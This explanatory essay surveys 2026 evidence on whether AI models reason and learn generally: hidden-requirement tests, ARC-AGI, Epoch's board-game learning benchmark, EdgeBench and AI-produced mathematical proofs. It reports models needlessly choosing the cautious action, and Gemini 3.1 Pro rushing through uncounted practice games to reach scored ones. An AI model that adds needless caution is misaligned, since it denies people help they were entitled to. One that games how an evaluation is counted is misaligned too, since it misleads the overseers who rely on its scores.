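Even a correct answer can mislead, because a model may say "drive" simply out of a habit of choosing the cautious option. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can perfectly well walk. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing a few words changes the sensible action. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in every version, so ambiguous wording can't explain many of the errors. Each model's selectivity is

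selectivity = P(demanding action when necessary) − P(demanding action when unnecessary),

where the demanding action is the one the hidden requirement calls for, such as taking the car. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, although it gets every version of the original question right. Results for four of the ten models are below, with the last column calculated from unrounded figures.

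| Who answered | Demanding action when necessary | Demanding action when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models chose the demanding action when it was unnecessary more often than they missed it when it was needed. Nine were less selective than the raters, though this comparison favours the raters because their own answers decided which scenarios stayed in the test. Most of the misses involved an object that has to be at the destination. For example, when asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

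An irrelevant clause, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference, so current models cope with at least some of the distractions that affected older ones. Irrelevant numbers may do more harm, because they can prompt a model to calculate. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests full of figures, such as a plan to refuel an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed, so these rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

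When Wu and colleagues asked about the missing fact without the misleading task, models could often supply it. They also report that simple prompts greatly reduce the errors. But prompting can also add errors. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, it got no better at noticing real requirements and needlessly chose the demanding action 31 percentage points more often.

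The two tests also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective of Li and colleagues' ten models, but it came tenth of 12 in Wu and colleagues' test, where it avoided only 14.4% of the traps. One test offers a choice between two actions and the other allows a free reply, so the format may affect the results a lot. Noticing an unstated requirement may also involve more than one skill in these models.

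Other elementary failures may have little to do with logic. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, but reading a clock requires accurate vision as well as a simple rule.

### From coloured grids to games

ARC tasks avoid everyday associations almost entirely. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid has a small red shape on the left and a large blue one on the right, and only the blue shape remains in the second grid. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the shape on the right or the largest shape. In the next pair, a large green shape on the left remains and a small blue one on the right disappears, so of these three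 rules only keeping the largest shape fits both pairs.

Each ARC-AGI task has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for a task from the original set, ARC-AGI-1. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that AI systems stayed below 20% on that set for five years, until reasoning models and new training methods began raising scores in 2024.

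ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but combines several rules or steps in each task, which takes people about five minutes. That May, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that leading models scored about 3%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's own contest, which limits computing power, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

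For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the static grids with games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The score for a level is

(actions a good human player needs / actions the model needs)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched the human on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%.

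ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

Models have improved extremely quickly on the private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
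|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's report on ARC Prize's results for the year.

### Why the harness matters so much

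Differences in memory explain most of the gap between the last two columns. OpenAI had complained about how the official harness handled memory before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

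This score is higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that on the private games, which are harder. On the old harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict about harnesses. A harness that researchers at Duke University built by hand raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted OpenAI's argument in part. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

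The two scores measure different things. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, so it has to judge which discoveries it will need later. Testing with the provider's features is closer to how customers use the model, and to how people play, since people remember what they were just thinking. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness, so keeping its memory helped it more than extra reasoning on each move.

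But memory can't explain the whole rise, because Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness. ARC Prize concludes that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar game and act on it efficiently. It doesn't conclude that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

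### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers could also have raised the scores by training on similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how this could work. A model generates more tasks of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training would cover most of the rules a test designer is likely to think of, so a test task would no longer be very new to the model.

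ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two sets, deliberately or not. Its prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

A very small model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on ARC tasks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch in about four hours on a single processor. The network solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, and the skill behind it may not extend even to harder tasks in the same format.

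ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games harder than the public ones and giving them different mechanics. A developer could still train a model on the general routine of exploring, recording rules and recovering from dead ends.

Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect familiarity with the test's format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and compares its results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

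ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly true. The Witness results are hard to explain if the model had only become better at unfamiliar games in general. They don't show what Anthropic trained it on or explain how Astra achieved its much higher score. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended, but the sequel probably shares a lot with the original.

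### Finding a shorter description

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to ARC for another reason. He thinks it tests whether a system behaves like a person, which is not the same as being intelligent. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes an alternative based on compression and prediction. The list 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has a short description, "the squares of the whole numbers", which also predicts the next entry. A random list has no description much shorter than itself. Zenil sees the history of science as a search for short, predictive descriptions, as when astronomers replaced long records of planetary positions with a model of how planets move.

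Zenil's team tested language models on abstraction, on inferring the process that produced a set of data, and on predicting and generating short sequences. Newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as a sign that developers tune models to human-style tests without improving the underlying ability.

This is evidence for the narrow view, and the test has a clear theoretical basis. But the interview appeared in June 2026, before Opus 5 and Astra. In the ARC games, Astra wrote notes that reduced each game to a compact set of symbols and rules, which looks a lot like the compression Zenil has in mind. Zenil also said that pattern matching with more data had taken language models further than he expected, although he still thinks they need to be combined with symbolic methods.

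### Whether one ability could produce both results

A model can have a general ability to reason and not use it every time. The ARC games help a model in ways that the car wash question does not. It is clear from the start that there is a hidden rule to find. If a guess is wrong, the game soon responds in an unexpected way, and the model can try something else. The games also contain no words, so no familiar phrase such as "50 metres away" suggests an answer. The prompting experiments with Claude fit this explanation, because the same model answered correctly once it had written down what the trip was for.

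Separate skills would explain the combination of puzzle success and elementary errors just as well, so these results don't decide between the general and narrow views. Developers can generate and score any number of games, but writing practice questions for every unstated requirement in ordinary life is much harder. The needless caution in Li and colleagues' test also looks more like a learned preference than a conclusion from the facts.

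The car wash studies do rule out the claim that models reason validly whatever the subject, at least for the models tested. The car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 50 metres or five kilometres, but the models' conclusions changed with the distance, the wording and the length of the prompt. Most of these models are older than Astra, and newer ones may do better. However, a correct answer to the car wash question is no longer good evidence of reasoning, because models may have seen it in training.

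Scientific work often has similar unstated requirements. A biologist might ask which of two stains is cheaper for 400 slides when neither binds to her tissue. A model that can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game might still compare the prices without pointing out that neither stain would work.

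## Learning a new task from experience

Technicians and scientists get better at their jobs over months by remembering what went wrong. The three views differ on whether models can do the same. If the gains are general, a model should improve with practice even at a task that no developer trained it on. If they are narrow, its tenth attempt should be little better than its first. If models gain breadth only when developers train them for it, practice should help mainly with tasks that resemble the training material. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing earlier ones, and Patel thinks current models lack it.

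### The same board game, ten times

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this ability by having models play one board game repeatedly. Epoch chose the game because few people play it, so models probably haven't memorised good strategies, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision matters little. The player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and pursues missions. Epoch uses only the first five in-game days of a 20-to-25-day campaign. Those five days include 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours.

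In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) explain the rule that makes the game hard. Players build a deck of 24 cards before each playthrough. Threats cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The cards therefore serve as the player's health, time and resources. Experts first deal with whatever is causing fatigue, using few resources, and then pursue an objective.

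By default, a model plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. It can read the rulebook, look up cards and write notes. Most models can keep 250,000 tokens of the session in context, and a single playthrough exceeds that limit several times. Each time, software replaces the record with a summary, called compaction, so only the notes reliably preserve details from earlier playthroughs.

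A high final score could reflect skill that the model had from the start. Epoch therefore also gives the model a run of just two playthroughs, tells it to score as highly as possible immediately, and subtracts:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice.

If a model reaches 11 objectives after practice and 8 without it, its learning score is 3. Each figure is the best of two attempts, so the longer run gets no extra chances at a lucky result.

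### No improvement in July

Epoch published its first results in July 2026, before it introduced the learning score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives one experienced human player reached. They did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

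The models kept making the same basic mistake of letting fatigue build up too fast, which ended their days early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. An expert therefore gets about 15 rounds a day, or 75 over the five days, while these models got fewer than 40. A person who noticed this would probably start to play more defensively.

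The models also explored very little. Players choose among 32 broad types of deck, and Ou and Burnham estimate that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer types than the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could, to get to the ones that counted.

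The models had difficulty both working out lessons to put in their notes and applying lessons that someone else had written down. When Ou and Burnham gave them a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more specific guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Ou and Burnham concluded that models remain fairly limited by their training distributions. They thought focused training could probably improve performance on such games, but that AI companies hadn't made it a priority. At that point the results favoured the narrow view, since these models did well at many other complicated tasks but couldn't improve at this one over 30 attempts.

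### One powerful card

In September, Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it.

Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, and a model could get a perfect score by finding one trick. The best human player had used the same trick, so Epoch accepted it as legitimate. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, which suggests that the ban did little to distort comparisons with older results. With Astra's release, Epoch began to see average scores above the median human's, and occasionally scores as good as the best human's.

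Finding an overlooked strategy is an achievement, but it counts as learning from experience only if practice led to it. Astra could also have spotted the card's potential while reading the rules. High scores alone don't show which happened. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports on another Epoch benchmark, where models could barely win this card game a few months earlier but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. That improvement was from one generation of models to the next, so it doesn't show that any model got better by playing.

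The learning scores are more direct evidence. In July they were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one experimental setting with ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch also observed that more capable models took better notes.

Epoch now runs each experiment only five times, so some of these gains could be luck. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two objectives, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.5 between two five-run averages. A gain of five would be hard to explain as luck, although it is the best result from several settings. A gain of two would be much less certain for any one model, but luck is a poor explanation when several models improve.

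People who think the gains are general would expect this kind of progress, and it is hard to explain if the gains are strictly narrow. But it also fits the view that developers can broaden a model's abilities by training it on more kinds of tasks, because nobody outside the companies knows whether they have started training models on long games or on keeping notes. If they have trained a note-taking habit that works in any game, that training has produced quite a general skill.

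It isn't clear how much the newest models can improve with practice. People may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, but Epoch stopped its runs of 18 playthroughs in September because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect. The larger learning scores it reported in October compare only ten playthroughs with two.

### Thirteen people and an outside audit

In July and August, Epoch recruited 15 people through its staff's personal and professional networks to play under conditions as close to the models' as it could make them. Two dropped out. The others had varied experience with games, and some had played this one before. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and a 50% bonus for reaching 15. Epoch labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", but the newest models soon made that label out of date.

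The human baseline is the median of only 13 volunteers, who may not represent people in general. They could also use the card that Epoch later banned, which puts models that play without it at a slight disadvantage. Learning scores are even harder to compare. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch subtracted each participant's scores in their first two playthroughs from those in their last two. Participants knew that the early games wouldn't count and might have taken them less seriously, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch read the records of play and found no sign of this.

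Epoch also hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version. The auditors called the game "extremely well constructed" and said it "may measure continual learning", but they thought its set-up drew out too little of what models can do. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Compaction could interrupt a game without warning. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them more practice.

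Epoch rejected the first two suggestions because it regards keeping good notes and coping with interruptions as part of the ability it wants to measure. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. The criticism matters most for the July results, because a model that fails to improve in one set-up might improve in another. Lowering the compaction limit alone raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, which is as much as most of the newer models gain from practice.

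### Twelve hours on one task

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 looked much better in another study from the same month. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, tested five models on 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each task would take an expert 57 hours on average. The agents worked for at least 12 hours, running their own tests and submitting work to a separate judge, which applied hidden criteria and returned a score or comments.

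Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve, which the researchers call log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, and t_mid is the time taken to reach half that ceiling. With a larger β, the rise happens over a narrower range of times. For Opus 4.8, S_max = 55 points, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 1 reproduce the published scores to within half a point. These values are rough estimates from those scores, not the researchers' own fit.

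| Hours | Opus 4.8's score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

On this curve, Opus 4.8 gets halfway to its ceiling in 48 minutes, and going from 12 to 24 hours would add less than two points.

The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part makes its neighbours easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, progress per unit of logarithmic time is β × x × (1 − x). Progress is slow early on because the agent has solved little that could help it, and slow near the end because little remains to solve. The rate is 0.25β at x = 0.5 and 0.09β at x = 0.9. The researchers warn that the law can fail on tasks with a strong bottleneck, where the agent can't make progress on anything else until it solves one hard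 part.

The extremely close fit is less informative than it sounds, because the score is always the best so far and so can never fall, and averaging smooths out most of the irregularity. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The formula also predicted the second half of each run from the first 6.5 hours to within a point, but Opus 4.8 gained only about three points in that half. Outsiders can check only some of this, because ByteDance Seed (2026) initially released 51 of the tasks, including four of the 39 in science and machine learning.

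### Search without learning

A rising best score doesn't show that an agent is learning. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a task and makes random attempts, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The best of k attempts will average

100k / (k + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/k).

This gives 50 after one attempt, 75 after three and about 86 after six. It is also exactly the log-sigmoid formula with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of one attempt and a β of 1. An agent that learned nothing could therefore produce the same curve by luck, so the curve is not enough to distinguish learning from search.

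ByteDance's researchers tested this possibility by comparing, on 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Luck can't account for the difference, because both had the same total time. But the continuous run also kept its unfinished work. If an agent spends two hours building a program and the next ten improving it, part of its advantage comes from not having to build the program again.

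A GPT-5.5 agent raised its score within a single run when it had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational wave that physicists detected. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. After general changes to the signal processing stopped helping, the judge's comments showed that the largest error was in the motion of the source. The agent concentrated on that error and made its biggest jump of the run. Its best score went from 42.8 to 67.0. This was more purposeful than random search, but nobody then gave the agent a second signal to see whether it had become quicker at the work.

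The researchers also report that learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models had made similarly poor first attempts. GPT-5.5, in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex had in September 2025, and a larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements. But models that make similar first attempts may still differ in what they already know. If two chemists both fail with their first method, the one who already knows five others will improve faster without learning any more from the failure.

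A test of lasting learning has to separate the practice from the later task. Researchers at MIT did this by leaving 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated desert island for 30 hours with no goal. According to UA.News' *AI agents performed better after free exploration*, which relays a TechCrunch report, these agents generally did better on later tasks than identical models that had never been there. Six of them had discovered that a block travels farther if they release it while jumping. The work was not yet peer-reviewed, and the later tasks were set in the same simulated world. Still, the agents applied what they had learned to tasks they hadn't known about while exploring, which a search for one high score can't show.

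### Notes, long context and new weights

An agent can store experience in written notes, in its context (the text the model is currently processing) or in its weights. Each method loses something a person would normally keep.

Notes take little compute to write, and people can read and correct them. They can outlast a session and pass from one copy of a model to another. But they contain only what the agent thought worth writing down, and some skills are hard to put into words. A biologist may recognise a badly prepared slide at a glance but struggle to explain how. The agent also has to find the right note at the right moment and act on it.

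Better organisation can help with that. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that receives a short prompt before each decision instead of its full history. The prompt contains the relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and advice for the current situation. Adding the advice raised the agent's wins from three games in ten to six. If the advice made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 18% of the time. Advice written by people worked equally well, so the gain shows that the agent can use stored lessons, not that it can discover them. The better evidence of learning is that agents with memory of earlier games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those without it reached only levels 2 to 4.

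Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims a far larger effect. In a simulated amusement park, the company's system improved its result almost fortyfold over seven attempts by saving strategies that worked and discarding the rest. Cognizant sells this kind of system, and the figure comes from a single series of runs, so a bad first attempt may have inflated it.

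Storing more material can also hurt an agent's performance. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually gave agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Some agents got worse at tasks they had solved before, with a loss of 34.7% in the worst case, although their weights hadn't changed. An agent that adds a page of notes every day could have the same problem.

Context preserves more than notes do, because the agent doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one, and the gap was still 4.4 points after 12 hours. Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. But in Epoch's board game, only Anthropic's Fable models benefited significantly from a longer context. The context also fills up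 eventually, and a new session starts without it.

Changing the weights, the only one of the three methods that alters the model itself, can store skills that nobody could write down, and these skills take up no room in the context. But it can take a great deal of practice. A hobbyist trained a small network from scratch to play the original Slay the Spire, using a method modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The network needed about 460,000 games to win once and 13.8 million to win 90% of the time at the hardest setting, according to HeadTopics' *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達*. No person could play that many games, but the finished network wins far more often at that setting than the language models in Epoch's tests.

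A language model starts with much more knowledge, so it should need less practice. Yin and colleagues' model made most of its gains within about 1,000 prompts, though it may mostly have been using existing knowledge better. New training can also damage old skills, as Huan and colleagues found with training by imitation. A company that updated its agent's weights every night would have to keep checking that the agent could still do last month's work.

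## From mathematics to the empirical sciences

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can produce new results. During 2026 they went from solving minor open questions to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But computers can check mathematical proofs, whereas they can check very little in biology or medicine. Success in mathematics can't show whether the same models are just as good at reasoning about experiments or much worse.

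### From set problems to open ones

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the early score, but probably not by much. If 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get right, all the successes would have come from the other 29, and the early score would rise from 5% to about 9%.

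Those problems already had known answers. For open problems, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a month-by-month history that begins with modest results. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians generally considered these relatively easy, and one turned out to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In February, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 of Erdős's problems and solved four open ones by itself (0.6%). The same month, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research. Experts accepted about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model and six of Aletheia's.

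The results then became much more important. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is roughly that a system of polynomial formulas can always be reversed if it passes a certain test. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by calculating one determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output, without knowing how the model found it. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

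### What had been verified by December 2026

In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof constructs a flow that starts at rest and reaches infinite speed in a finite time, known as blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents this as a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million prize problems. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

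The flow needs a smooth outside force. Clay's statement of the problem allows such a force, but most people mean the version without one, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, and the code passed the computer's check. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the argument in the 166-page paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked for a Lean translation, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the check confirmed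 the theorem without revealing the error in the argument they had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper controls a solution using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. They claim only that people still have to read the paper, not that it is wrong.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II* (both 2026), Lei and Ren, two specialists at Fudan University, rewrite OpenAI's proof over more than 280 pages, simplify some steps and call the work "a major advance". Their account shows that experts can follow the proof and improve its presentation, though it isn't a referee's report. Clay said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be slow.

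On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted. If each family counts as one problem, the claimed success rate was about one in eleven. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

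OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others. Liu, whose research group builds AI systems for checking proofs, reports that one of these systems found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Such mistakes can be minor, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to turn out right or repairable. But most of them have no Lean proof, and he worries that some of those may contain serious errors.

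Few people have read much of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialism. He found seven relevant, and only one had a full Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper.

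Press accounts differ on how well outsiders have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the code states the right problem. But the same paper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. Later checks support the second account. Anthropic researchers cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Sutherland each checked it with favourable results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*.

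Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. The result would be stronger than OpenAI's, but nobody else can fully check it until the team releases a file of numerical data.

| Result, 2026 | Computer check of the theorem | Human reading of the argument |
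|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Not needed for acceptance | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Complete within a day | Terence Tao explained it |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Complete | Two specialists rewrote it |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | About 42% of main results | Patchy, with three withdrawals |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Complete, with outside certification | A 265-page account is still unfinished |
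| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Incomplete until the data file appears | No independent check |

### How small pulses hold back an infinite force

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is long, but its main step is possible to follow. The equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is the outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own momentum along, and Δu describes viscosity, the friction within the fluid. The fluid also has to keep its volume.

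The proof requires a flow that blows up while the force f stays smooth. Without the smoothness condition, anyone could choose a velocity that becomes infinite at time 1, substitute it into the left-hand side and call the result f. But f would then normally become infinite too, and we already expect an infinite force to produce an infinite speed.

It starts with a swirl around an axis. The swirl's core shrinks as time approaches 1, and the speed grows like λ^(−1−δ), where λ is the core's width and δ is a small positive constant. Putting this swirl into the equation leaves a remainder. Most of it is harmless, but part comes from a stress, an imbalance in the flow of momentum, inside a ring around the axis. The stress grows like λ^(−2−δ), so a smooth force can't supply it.

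The proof supplies it with pulses, which are rapid, short-lived waves inside the ring. A wave can average to zero and still carry momentum, because momentum flow depends on the square of the velocity. If the wave's velocity is a cos θ, its average over a full cycle is 0, but the average of its square is a²/2. The wave therefore needs an amplitude of 4 to cancel a stress of 8.

The pulses are smaller than the swirl. Their squared speed has to match the stress, so their speed is about λ^(−1−δ/2), which grows more slowly than the swirl's λ^(−1−δ). They also stay inside the ring, so the swirl outside it still blows up.

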